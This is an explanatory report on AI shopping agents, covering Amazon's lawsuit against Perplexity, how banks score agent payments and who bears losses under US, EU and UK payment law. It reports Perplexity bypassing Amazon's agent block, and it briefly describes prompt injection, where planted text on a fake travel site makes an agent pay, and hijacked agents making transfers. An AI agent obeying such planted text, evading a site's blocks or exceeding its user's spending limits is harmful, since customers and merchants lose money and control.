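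Most shops will probably want to limit what agents can do. A signature identifies an agent's developer even when the developer's internet addresses change, so a shop can cap orders per hour for each developer. It can also set a maximum order value, bar agents from buying gift cards and other easily resold goods, or let unsigned agents search but not pay. An airline might want to limit searches too, since an agent that checks fares every few minutes for eleven days uses the airline's servers but brings in no money until it buys.

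Asking the customer to step in is best kept for expensive or unusual orders. Puzzles such as picking out the traffic lights are a poor check, because capable agents can solve many of them and criminals can pay people to solve them. Confirmation through the phone number on an existing account is better evidence. The Lisbon customer has never used the airline, however, so the airline would have only the number in the agent's order, and a thief could supply one just as easily.

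### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon blocks agents it hasn't approved, and its lawsuit against Perplexity is the best test so far of whether American law supports a shop that does this. The lawsuit concerns the Assistant built into Perplexity's Comet browser. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, describes how the Assistant works. When a customer asks for an item, the Assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page in the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.

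Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that its AI products couldn't use the store. On 19 August 2025 Amazon added a technical barrier. Perplexity got around it within 24 hours by updating Comet, according to Amazon's complaint as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The two companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the Assistant's user-agent string to get around the barrier. In a letter on 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Amazon sued in November.

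Amazon argues that agents should identify themselves because its Conditions of Use require them to be open about what they are. It has since compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address and card details. Nobody expects Safari to need a shop's permission, and on this view the Assistant is also software that carries out its user's wishes.

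An agent may also have an innocent reason to present itself as Chrome. Meunier and Major point out that an agent built on the same software as Chrome may use a Chrome-like string so that pages display properly. A separate signature would let it do that and still identify itself. In this case, though, Perplexity chose not to send an identifying string, which would have allowed Amazon to block the Assistant, and the court placed that choice at the core of the dispute.

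Amazon and Perplexity also disagree about whether a shop may refuse an agent. Perplexity said that users have the right to choose their own AI assistants and that Amazon was protecting its advertising business (Sriram and Nair (2025)). It also said that customers' login details stayed on their own devices. Amazon argued that Perplexity needed permission from Amazon as well as from the shoppers using its agent. It relied on an earlier case in which a company called Power Ventures was held liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

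The district court sided with Amazon, though the judge had indicated that the case was close. On 9 March 2026 the judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The appeals court suspended the order about a week later, before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026), and threw it out on 4 August.

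The appeal depended on the meaning of "accesses" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Amazon had to show that Perplexity itself had entered Amazon's computers. The judges decided that Amazon probably couldn't show this, because the customer's browser contacts Amazon and Perplexity's servers never do so directly. They treated the Assistant as a tool that the customer was using. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

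Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the court either. Amazon said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, but the judges found this harm more abstract than the harms courts had recognised in earlier cases. They also thought it unclear how far customers would hold the Assistant responsible for a worse shopping experience, given that they had chosen to use it. The evidence of security risks was weak, since only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site and that site wasn't Amazon.

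Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. That goes further than the ruling. The court decided only whether Amazon's chance of winning justified an injunction before trial, and it limited its holding to the facts before it. It left open whether Perplexity could control the Assistant in a way that would count as entering Amazon's servers. An agent that runs on its developer's own computers and contacts the shop from there would be harder to defend. The ruling also doesn't require a shop to admit anyone, and the judges noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

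Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, notes that Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law. If Amazon can prove its accusation about the servers, the factual basis of the August ruling could also change.

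Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

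Amazon has the stronger argument on identification. A shop can't set sensible limits for agents, or recognise the well-behaved ones, if they all pose as people. But a developer has little reason to identify its agent if the shop will respond by blocking it. If large shops block every agent that signs its requests, the agents that still get in will mostly be those that pose as people.

Whether a shop should be free to refuse a customer's chosen agent is harder to judge. An airline that refuses agents mainly loses its own sales. Amazon, however, runs a huge marketplace, earns money from advertising and is developing its own shopping agents, so it benefits when customers can't use a rival's. Its new reliance on contract law also brings customers into the dispute, because they agreed to its Conditions of Use. Muse users who tried to shop on Amazon that weekend saw a pop-up message that an unauthorised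 agent was violating those conditions.

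## How the card issuer decides whether to approve

If the airline lets the agent check out, the customer's bank has seconds to approve or decline the $480 payment. The bank sees a charge at three in the morning from an airline the customer has never used.

### How a bank scores a payment

Besides checking the card and the available credit, the issuer uses a statistical model to estimate the chance of fraud. Engineers train the model on past payments, using cardholders' later reports to mark the fraudulent ones. The model gives each new payment a fraud score by comparing it with that history and with the customer's own habits. The issuer approves payments with low scores and declines those with high ones. If the airline uses 3-D Secure, the issuer can also ask the customer to verify their identity before the payment request arrives.

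The networks supply much of this technology. According to FF News, Mastercard's Decision Intelligence combines information about the account, purchase, merchant and device into a score for the bank. A newer version also looks at how these relate to one another, and takes less than 50 milliseconds. Finextra's *Visa launches AI powered fraud prevention tools* describes a comparable Visa tool for online card payments. Banks can also delegate part of the decision to Mastercard through a service called On-Demand Decisioning, which lets Mastercard answer for the bank or change the bank's answer before the merchant receives it.

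An agent changes some of the inputs to the score much more than others:

| Input | Customer books by hand | Agent books overnight | Still useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device and browser | A phone the bank knows | A new cloud browser | Only if the bank recognises the agent |
| Internet address | Home or mobile | Data centre | Only if the bank recognises the agent |
| Typing and touch | The customer's usual rhythm | None | No |
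| Time of day | Evening | 3 a.m. | Hardly |
| Merchant new to the customer | Yes | Yes | Less, because agents shop around |
| Amount against past spending | Ordinary | Ordinary | Yes |
| Merchant's fraud record | Good | Good | Yes |

The American Banker opinion article *Banks need to be at the table* argues that an agent has no meaningful internet address, no device fingerprint and no behavioural signals. That is roughly right for an agent running in the cloud, but not for one running in the customer's own browser.

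Banks could retrain their models, but they have few examples to learn from. In May 2026 Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent & control* put agents' share of online purchases at about 0.4% by number and 0.2% by value. The fraud reports may also be inaccurate. If customers who receive the wrong ticket tell their bank that they never authorised the purchase, and the bank records it as fraud, the model will overestimate how often agents' purchases are fraudulent.

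### A challenge while the customer sleeps

Most of the device information reaches the issuer through 3-D Secure, the step where a legitimate payment is most likely to fail. For the Lisbon purchase, the issuer's server can't match the cloud browser to the customer, so it requires a code, which it sends to the customer's phone.

Suppose an agent is buying a flight and reaches a page that asks for a code sent to the customer's phone. The agent doesn't have the code, so the challenge times out and the airline cancels the order. The customer had enough credit and wanted the flight, but the issuer never received a payment request to approve.

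An agent that can read the customer's messages may complete the order by entering the verification code, but the issuer then has a record suggesting that the cardholder was present. The issuer may also have become liable for any fraud loss, because a successful 3-D Secure check usually shifts that liability from the merchant to the issuer.

FBT Gibbons warns banks that they may be turning away more and more legitimate purchases this way, and advises them to decide how their servers should treat agents they recognise. The firm also reports that approval rates vary significantly with how strictly each issuer sets its server, though it gives no figures. Where the law doesn't require authentication, the airline can skip 3-D Secure and send the payment straight for approval. The issuer then gets less information about the device, but it usually stands to lose less if it approves the payment.

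### The cut-off for approval

A simple rule shows how much the possible loss matters. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, m the issuer's gain from approving a good payment, and L its loss from approving a fraudulent one. Declining earns nothing. Approving earns, on average,

(1 − p) × m − p × L

which is positive when p is below m/(m + L).

Suppose the issuer would earn $8 from the Lisbon payment if it is genuine and lose the full $480 if it is fraudulent. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The cut-off for the chance of fraud is 8/488, or about 1.6%, so the issuer should decline even a payment it is 98% sure is genuine. If the merchant bears the fraud loss and the issuer loses only $20 handling the complaint, the cut-off rises to 8/28, or about 29%, and the issuer should approve a payment with a one-in-four chance of being fraudulent.

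Authentication can make an issuer less willing to approve a payment, because it can shift the loss from fraud to the issuer. Suppose a payment has a 5% chance of being fraudulent and the merchant would bear the loss, so the issuer approves it. If a passkey check cuts the chance to 3% but makes the issuer bear the loss, the issuer should decline, even though the payment is safer. Authentication therefore has to reduce the risk a great deal before it helps a purchase get approved.

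Liability also affects whether a bank has any reason to identify agents. Imagine 1,000 payments of $480 that all look like the overnight booking, of which 50 are fraudulent. Now suppose that 800 of them carry a reliable marker showing that a registered agent is paying, and that only four of those are fraudulent:

| | Genuine | Fraudulent | Fraud rate | If the issuer bears fraud | If the merchant bears fraud |
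|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All payments, no markers | 950 | 50 | 5% | Decline | Approve |
| Payments with a marker | 796 | 4 | 0.5% | Approve | Approve |
| Payments without one | 154 | 46 | 23% | Decline | Approve |

An issuer that bears the fraud losses would decline all 1,000 payments if it couldn't read the markers. By reading them, it can approve 796 genuine purchases while letting through four fraudulent ones. An issuer that loses only $20 per fraudulent payment approves everything either way, and merchants lose $24,000. That issuer has little reason to pay for a system that reads the markers. Whoever sets the liability rules therefore also influences which checks banks build.

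In practice, a customer whose card fails may switch to another bank's card for good, so m could be well above $8. If m were $50, the first cut-off would rise from 1.6% to 9.4%. The rule also covers only fraud, so it wouldn't stop the purchase of the ticket for 9 May.

### Markers, scores, alerts and limits

Visa's and Mastercard's agent tokens already give issuers such a marker, so a bank can rely less on the device and more on the customer's spending history. But thieves can still try to enrol stolen cards. A Visa executive says in PYMNTS's *Visa Says AI Can Shop* that issuing tokens "became a vector for fraud" and that Visa now gives banks a risk score at that step.

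A bank could also score each agent on its record. Ant International, the global payments arm of China's Ant Group, has built something similar into its protocol for digital wallets. According to FX News Group's *Ant International introduces open-sourced Agentic Mobile Protocol*, the protocol's Agent Trust Rating determines whether an agent is trustworthy and controls how much it may do on its own. The rating method is proprietary, so outsiders can't judge how well it works. Visa's Agent Score, despite its similar name, lets merchants check whether their websites are ready for agents (PYMNTS's *Visa Launches AI and Stablecoin Tools to Power Agentic Commerce*).

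A good record is weaker evidence of future behavior for an agent than for a person. The developer can update the software overnight and change how it behaves for every customer at once. The International Monetary Fund pointed out in an April note, cited in *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026), that the same prompt can produce different answers even without an update.

When the score is inconclusive, the issuer can check with the customer. A card payment can't wait for a reply, so the issuer typically declines it, sends a message asking "Was this you?" and lets the customer try again. This works well if the customer is awake and the price hasn't changed. If an agent attempted the purchase, the message should name the agent, because a customer who was asleep at the time might truthfully answer no. The agent also needs to be told that it can retry once the customer has replied, because repeated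 attempts before then will look like somebody testing a stolen card.

Customers can avoid the delay by setting limits in their banking app. Banks commonly let customers freeze a card or block certain kinds of spending, and a bank that recognises agent tokens could add a monthly limit on total spending by agents. A $500 limit would stop the second payment in the double booking that a signed mandate can fail to prevent, because the bank would see the payments to both airlines.

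Visa's live tests with more than 30 European issuers used spending limits and rules set by consumers, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *Visa expands AI and Cybersecurity strategy in Europe*. The agent developer can't change a limit set at the bank unless the customer has given the agent the banking password.

### "Know your agent" data for banks

A marker shows that an agent is paying but may give the bank little other information about it. In January 2026, the bank technology supplier FIS announced a service that lets issuers use "know your agent" (KYA) data alongside the card details. It expected to offer the service to all its card-issuing clients by the end of March. FIS presents the service as a way to identify agents' purchases and protect consumers from fraud, but these are aims rather than measured results.

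The data is most useful if every network means the same thing by a "verified" agent. On 10 September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa (2026) announced that they would work on common principles through BuildFin.ai, a platform convened by Singapore's central bank. Their plan has three parts:

- Operator traceability would link each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or business.
- Shared certification would assess agents against security and behavioural requirements.
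- Continuous monitoring would use identity and transaction data to keep those assessments up to date.

Certification could add the most, because Visa's registration checks don't cover how well an agent follows instructions. A behavioural test could include requests like the Lisbon one and count how often the agent buys the right ticket. The three companies haven't committed to anything that specific. Vaughn (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard*, objects that the framework was announced without specifications, governance or a timeline.

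Even under a shared framework, each network will keep its own verification and approval processes, so one might admit an agent that another rejects. This is sensible while nobody knows which tests predict fraud, but a bank that issues both Visa and Mastercard cards may have to interpret two sets of signals. Another group, the Agentic Payments Alliance, also plans joint research and tests on identifying agents. Its roughly two dozen members include both networks (American Banker's *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*).

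Business payments are an easier place to start because the parties usually know one another. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes a live pilot in which Billtrust, a company that helps suppliers collect payments, uses Visa's protocol to recognise a buyer's agent before another company, BILL, pays the invoice. In a separate test, an agent belonging to the South Korean card company Hyundai Card managed euros in an account at Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit. Kinexys verified the agent and compared each currency request with a signed mandate. Kinexys's own agent could then carry out the trade, refer it to a person or refuse it.

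A card issuer would like the same three choices for the Lisbon flight. But Kinexys dealt with one known agent and could read its mandate, while a consumer bank may face thousands of agents and often sees no mandate.

### Agents that log in to a bank account

Besides paying by card, some agents can act inside the customer's bank account to check a balance, pay a bill or transfer money. If the customer has shared the password with the agent, the bank sees a correct login, just as it would in an account takeover by a criminal with a stolen password.

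Faulkner (2026) explains in *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that older bots were easier to spot because their timing and navigation differed from a person's and they didn't come from the customer's device. An agent in the customer's own browser does come from that device. Faulkner runs Darwinium, which sells fraud detection, and writes that the banks it works with "cannot reliably distinguish" a customer from the customer's agent. Visa recently bought BioCatch, which is known for analysing how people type and handle their devices. American Banker links the purchase to the difficulty of telling good bots from bad ones.

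Banks look for account takeover partly by checking the order of events. A criminal who gets into an account will often use a new device, change the phone number that receives security codes, add a new payee and then send away most of the balance. An agent paying the usual electricity bill does none of this. But a cloud agent's first login also comes from a new device, and a customer may reasonably ask an agent to add a new payee, such as a plumber.

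The bank can avoid some of this uncertainty by basing its checks on what the visitor is trying to do. It might let an agent read a balance without interruption, but ask the customer to confirm a new payee or a higher spending limit. The bank has to send the confirmation request through a channel the agent can't access, so it can't use text messages if the agent can read them.

Open banking is a safer way to give an agent access to a bank account. The customer logs in on the bank's page and approves access for a named company, and the bank gives that company a digital key with limited permissions. The agent never needs the password, and the bank can cancel the key without locking the customer out. However, the named company may be an intermediary serving many agents, so the bank might not know which one is acting.

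US rules on who may have this access are unsettled. FBT Gibbons notes that in August 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began reconsidering who counts as a consumer's representative when requesting financial data, and whether a representative should owe the consumer a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the consumer's interest. The outcome could determine which agent developers can connect to bank accounts with the customer's permission.

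Even a properly connected agent can make a payment the customer didn't authorise. Faulkner describes a customer who authorises an assistant to manage some financial tasks. An attacker then hijacks the assistant and has it make a large transfer. The login is valid and the agent is the one the customer chose, so checking the agent's identity doesn't prevent the transfer. A transfer limit or a confirmation on the customer's phone might prevent it.

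### What banks expect and what they have measured

Mastercard cites research by the consultancy Accenture in which 78% of the financial institutions surveyed expected agent shopping to increase fraud significantly, and 85% thought their current systems and plans were insufficient. These figures reflect expectations, and Mastercard sells products that address these concerns.

In Darwinium's survey of 500 fraud, risk and security leaders, 55% reported legitimate agent activity linked to customers' accounts. This figure is hard to reconcile with Faulkner's statement that banks can't reliably tell agents from customers. Some respondents may have been guessing, or may have counted only agents that identified themselves, so the true share could be higher or lower.

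Banks also disagree about what to do in the meantime. American Banker reports that 48% of respondents in Darwinium's bank research allow AI transactions by default and monitor them afterwards, while 31% block them unless explicitly allowed. Either policy could make sense, depending on who pays for the fraud. Monitoring afterwards is reasonable for a card payment that the bank can still reverse, but a poor choice for an instant transfer to a criminal's account.

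No public data show how often issuers approve agents' payments compared with similar payments by people, or how many legitimate agent payments fail at a 3-D Secure challenge. Public data on fraud are also limited. Stripe describes fraud as "near zero" but gives neither a figure nor the number of payments. Visa says its tokens have cut fraud by 70% and raised approvals by 9% in Latin America and the Caribbean, but those figures cover all tokens, most of which are used by people rather than agents.

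Visa and its partner banks probably have some of the missing numbers from their Agentic Ready tests. Publishing them would help, but a small sample would leave the fraud rate uncertain. If a pilot had 300 payments and no fraud, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 payments without fraud. The customers would also need to be ordinary cardholders, because a test among invited bank staff gives thieves no chance to take part.

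## When the law treats an agent's purchase as unauthorised

Suppose the issuer approves the payment and the customer wakes up to a charge they won't accept. In the United States, the EU and the UK, the customer's bank must refund most or all of a payment that counts as unauthorised. If the payment counts as authorised, the customer bears the loss unless some other right applies. Three versions of the Lisbon purchase show how these rules fit agents:

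- A criminal hijacks the agent and spends $480 on a ticket for somebody else.
- The agent buys the right flight but pays $700, although the customer's limit was $500.
- The agent pays $480 for a flight on 9 May, which is within the limit but a day late.

### US debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E, which implements the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It defines a transfer as unauthorised if "a person other than the consumer" starts it without "actual authority" and the consumer "receives no benefit" from it.

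There is a large exception: a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer "furnished the access device" to the person who made it, unless the consumer has already told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an access device is a card, code or other means of access that the consumer can use to start transfers, so a banking password counts as one.

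When a transfer is unauthorised, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it:

| When the customer tells the bank | Most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the access device is lost or stolen | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the theft | No limit on transfers made after the 60 days |

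Suppose a hijacker takes $480 on Monday and $600 on Friday, and the customer notices the first theft on Monday but waits a week to call the bank. The customer could owe $50 for Monday's theft and $450 for Friday's if the bank shows that a prompt call would have prevented the second. Neither carelessness nor a contract can raise these limits. The bank can't impose any loss unless it has told the customer about the limits and whom to contact, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains. In court, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorised.

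### Two readings of "furnished"

A bank might argue that a customer who gave an agent access is responsible for any transfers that result. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) describes two ways to read the exception when a customer has been tricked into handing over an access device. Read literally, the exception applies because the customer did hand over the device. Under the official interpretation of Regulation E, it does not apply, because a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it got the device through fraud or robbery. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* adopt the second reading and conclude that a deceived consumer "has not furnished an access device".

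The victim of a hijacked agent has an even better case because they gave the criminal nothing. If the criminal stole the agent's login or stored card number, the transfer should count as unauthorised.

Prompt injection is harder to classify, for example when text planted on a fake travel site persuades the agent to pay. The criminal never holds the access device, and the customer chose the agent that makes the payment. The bank could compare this to a con artist persuading a person to send money, which Regulation E generally treats as an authorised payment. The customer could reply that the criminal started the transfer by manipulating the agent. The official comment on fraud doesn't settle this, because it covers criminals who obtained the access device.

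The other two purchases involve no fraud. For these, the bank can rely on another official comment, which makes a consumer fully liable for transfers by a family member or co-worker who exceeds their permission, until the consumer notifies the bank. If the same rule applies to an agent, the customer pays for both the $700 fare and the 9 May ticket. FBT Gibbons reaches a similar result for misdirected purchases, but its description of the customer as losing rights that exist for "every other electronic transaction" is too broad, because a different regulation covers credit cards.

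A customer could argue for a narrower reading when the agent paid with a limited token. Allowing a token to spend up to $500 gives much less access than sharing a banking password, which opens the whole account. If a fault let a $700 payment through, the customer could say they never furnished the means to make it. This argument wouldn't help with the 9 May ticket, which was within the token's limit.

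Customers who want to stop an agent should tell the bank as well as the developer. The exception ends when the customer notifies the financial institution, so switching the agent off in its own app may not be enough.

### Whether software counts as a "person"

In the text that Lexaris reproduces, Regulation E defines a person as "a natural person or an organization", which excludes a language model. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) says that US law can't hold an agent itself responsible. One of two other parties must therefore have made the payment.

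One view is that the customer started the transfer, using the agent as a tool. No "person other than the consumer" would then have started it, so neither the $700 fare nor the 9 May ticket could be unauthorised. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping assistant as its user's tool in August 2026, but it was interpreting a hacking law. The E-SIGN Act, a federal law on electronic contracts, allows software to form a contract if its action is "legally attributable" to the person it would bind. That leaves open whether an agent's mistake is attributable to the customer.

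The other candidate is the agent developer, an organisation. The developer may have lacked actual authority to spend $700, but the customer gave it access to the account, so the exception applies and the customer still pays.

A customer might argue that the exception doesn't apply because they gave access to software, which isn't a person. But the definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires a person, so the customer would have to persuade a court both that the developer made the payment and that only its software received the access device. A court that wanted to protect consumers might accept this, but the argument looks strained. Treating the developer as the person seems to fit better when the agent runs on the developer's servers, while treating the agent as the customer's tool is more natural when it runs in the customer's own browser.

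Some developers may also have duties. The CFPB treats a company as a financial institution if it issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers. A developer that offers its own payment wallet could meet that test and have to investigate its customers' complaints, but one whose agent only types in an existing card number probably wouldn't.

### US credit cards

Under Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, a credit card purchase is unauthorised if the person who used the card lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit (CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*). Actual authority is what the customer told the agent it could do, and implied authority is what reasonably goes with the task. Apparent authority exists when the customer's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that the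 agent has permission. Whether any of these exists usually depends on state law.

If an agent has no actual, implied or apparent authority to make a purchase, the cardholder is liable for at most $50. If it has any one of these, the cap does not apply, as the court explained in *Stieger v. Chevy Chase Sav. Bank, FSB*, available on Justia. In another case, available on FindLaw, an employee had neither actual nor implied authority to use a company's American Express card, but the appeals court held that the company could create apparent authority by repeatedly paying statements that listed the employee's charges. A customer who pays for months of an agent's purchases without complaint may likewise find it harder to claim that a later one was unauthorised.

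The hijacked purchase is the easiest of the three to resolve. Regulation Z's official comment covers a criminal who obtained the card or "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. The quoted words, which the equivalent comment on Regulation E lacks, give a customer a good argument when planted text makes the agent pay. The customer may not owe even the $50. When somebody without authority orders online using only the details printed on a card, the cardholder owes nothing, because nothing identified the user. A passkey might count as identification and make the customer liable for the $50.

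For the $700 fare, the issuer can point to a comment much like the one on family members in Regulation E. But apparent authority depends on what others could reasonably believe. If the $500 limit existed only in a chat with the agent, the airline had no reason to doubt the order. If the issuer or the airline's processor had a signed mandate showing the limit, it would be hard to argue that the customer seemed to permit $700. Even then, the customer would have to give up the ticket, because flying to Lisbon on it would be a benefit.

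The 9 May ticket is almost certainly authorised, at least by apparent authority. The customer sent the agent to buy a flight to Lisbon for up to $500, and the airline had no reason to think anything was wrong.

Under section 1026.13 of Regulation Z, a credit card customer can also dispute a billing error, which includes a charge for goods or services that the customer didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The customer must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. The issuer has two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute. Regulation E gives debit cardholders no equivalent right for these purchases, so they have to rely on the seller or the card networks' dispute rules.

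This right is valuable if the airline cancels the flight, but much less useful for the 9 May ticket, because the airline supplied exactly what the agent ordered. A customer who returns the wrong shoes unopened could at least argue that they never accepted them. The issuer might answer that the agent accepted the order as the customer's "designee", a word the regulation uses without mentioning software.

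*Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser*, from America's Credit Unions, calls Regulation Z's limits "much more expansive" than Regulation E's. That is true of the amounts but less true of the definition of unauthorised use, because Regulation Z also lets card issuers deny a claim on the basis of apparent authority.

An issuer that wants to make the cardholder pay must also conduct a reasonable investigation of the claim. According to the CFPB, it can compare the purchase with past spending, check where the goods went and ask what the cardholder knows about whoever used the card. It can't automatically reject a claim just because the cardholder refuses a particular request, presumably including one for the agent's chat history. But it may end the investigation if it has no other facts supporting the claim.

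Businesses get less protection than consumers. Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts. Regulation Z's $50 liability cap also applies to business credit cards, but a company with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to different terms. A firm may therefore want to read its card agreement before letting an agent buy web hosting.

### Consent and refunds in the EU and UK

Under PSD2 and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with their bank or other payment provider.

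If a customer denies authorising a payment, the provider must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical fault affected it. A record that the card or passkey was used isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. The provider must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the authorities. The customer must report the payment without undue delay, and within 13 months at the latest.

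The customer may have to bear up to €50 (£35 in the UK) of the loss if they could have noticed the theft before the payment. A grossly negligent customer may be liable for all of it. Gross negligence could become the main dispute when an agent is hijacked, because a bank might argue that giving an agent a banking password qualifies. Under American law, such carelessness doesn't affect the customer's liability. But if the European bank didn't require strong customer authentication, the customer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently. A bank that used the low-risk exemption to approve an overnight purchase would therefore have to refund even a negligent customer.

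The $700 fare should count as unauthorised if the consent the customer gave the bank included the $500 limit. If the bank never received the limit, it could argue that the customer had consented to whatever the agent submitted. The customer might then use a separate right to a refund, which they have eight weeks to claim. It covers card payments where the customer approved no exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected.

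Taylor Wessing goes further and argues that a purchase is generally unauthorised if it misses any of the customer's criteria, for example because the agent hallucinated. On that view, the provider that enabled the agent would have to refund the 9 May ticket. This is convincing if the bank offers the agent itself or if its contract makes the customer's prompt part of the consent, but less so if the prompt stayed with an outside developer. PSD2 requires consent to the payment, and the customer agreed to pay up to $500 for a flight. The departure date is a term of the ticket rather than the payment, and the bank may never have seen that date.

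| | US debit | US credit | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal steals the agent's access | Unauthorised | Unauthorised | Unauthorised, but gross negligence may matter |
| Planted text makes the agent pay | Unsettled | Probably unauthorised | Unsettled |
| $700 against a $500 limit | Probably authorised, unless a limited token changes the result | Depends on who could see the limit | Probably unauthorised if the limit was part of the consent |
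| $480 for the 9 May flight | Probably authorised | Probably authorised | Disputed |

### Banks' terms, regulators and Congress

Some banks are trying to settle by contract whether an agent's purchase is authorised. The version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) that took effect in May treated transactions by a customer's delegates as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend". It made the customer solely responsible for them unless the law prohibited that.

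In November Wells Fargo extended its terms to outside AI tools. Requests through such a tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", according to the bank's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), and the bank can block tools it doesn't want. The agreement itself, as quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), treats an agent's transactions as authorised by the customer "without further verification".

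This in effect writes the tool view into the contract. It can't remove the protection in a clear case of hijacking, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't let consumers sign away their rights. But it could help the bank in the case of the $700 fare, where the law is unclear and the bank can point to what the customer agreed to.

California is examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses onto customers who give AI agents access to their accounts (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026). *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies, by contrast, spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite.

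In June 2026 Representative Bill Foster asked congressional witnesses what happens when an agent makes an unauthorised payment. Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, replied that lawmakers and regulators should consider this, including "who is a consumer in that situation" (Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026)). The Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI* identifies possible gaps in both the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and the Truth in Lending Act, but the association did not ask for immediate new regulation. Banks may prefer to leave the rules as they are while the unclear cases mostly favour them.

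At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026)). Neither federal regulation currently assigns the loss that way, and courts may have to settle the question first. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents' transactions to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

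### Instant transfers and stablecoins

An agent could also pay the airline by instant bank transfer. The money arrives within seconds, and the customer's bank generally can't take it back without the recipient's cooperation. Regulation E and PSD2 still apply, so a customer whose agent is hijacked keeps the right to a refund from their own bank. But the customer gives up the credit card billing-error right and the card networks' chargeback process, so if the airline takes the money and cancels the flight, the customer has to pursue the airline. Banks in the euro area must now check whether the payee's name matches the account before sending a transfer. This check may expose a fake airline using somebody else's account, but not one that opened an account under its own name.

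Stablecoin payments give customers less protection. Coinbase's x402 protocol has no chargebacks, and if the customer alone controls the wallet, Regulation E doesn't help either, because no institution holds the account and could owe a refund. FBT Gibbons says that Regulation E doesn't protect x402 customers, but that is too definite for a wallet that a company holds for the customer. In 2023, a federal judge in New York accepted that cryptocurrency can count as "funds" under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. The CFPB proposed in January 2025 to apply Regulation E to some stablecoin accounts, then withdrew the proposal that May. A customer with a company-held wallet can therefore argue that Regulation E applies, but can't be sure of winning.

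In the EU, a stablecoin tied to one official currency legally counts as electronic money, so customers there whose wallets are held by a company have a stronger claim to PSD2's refund rights.

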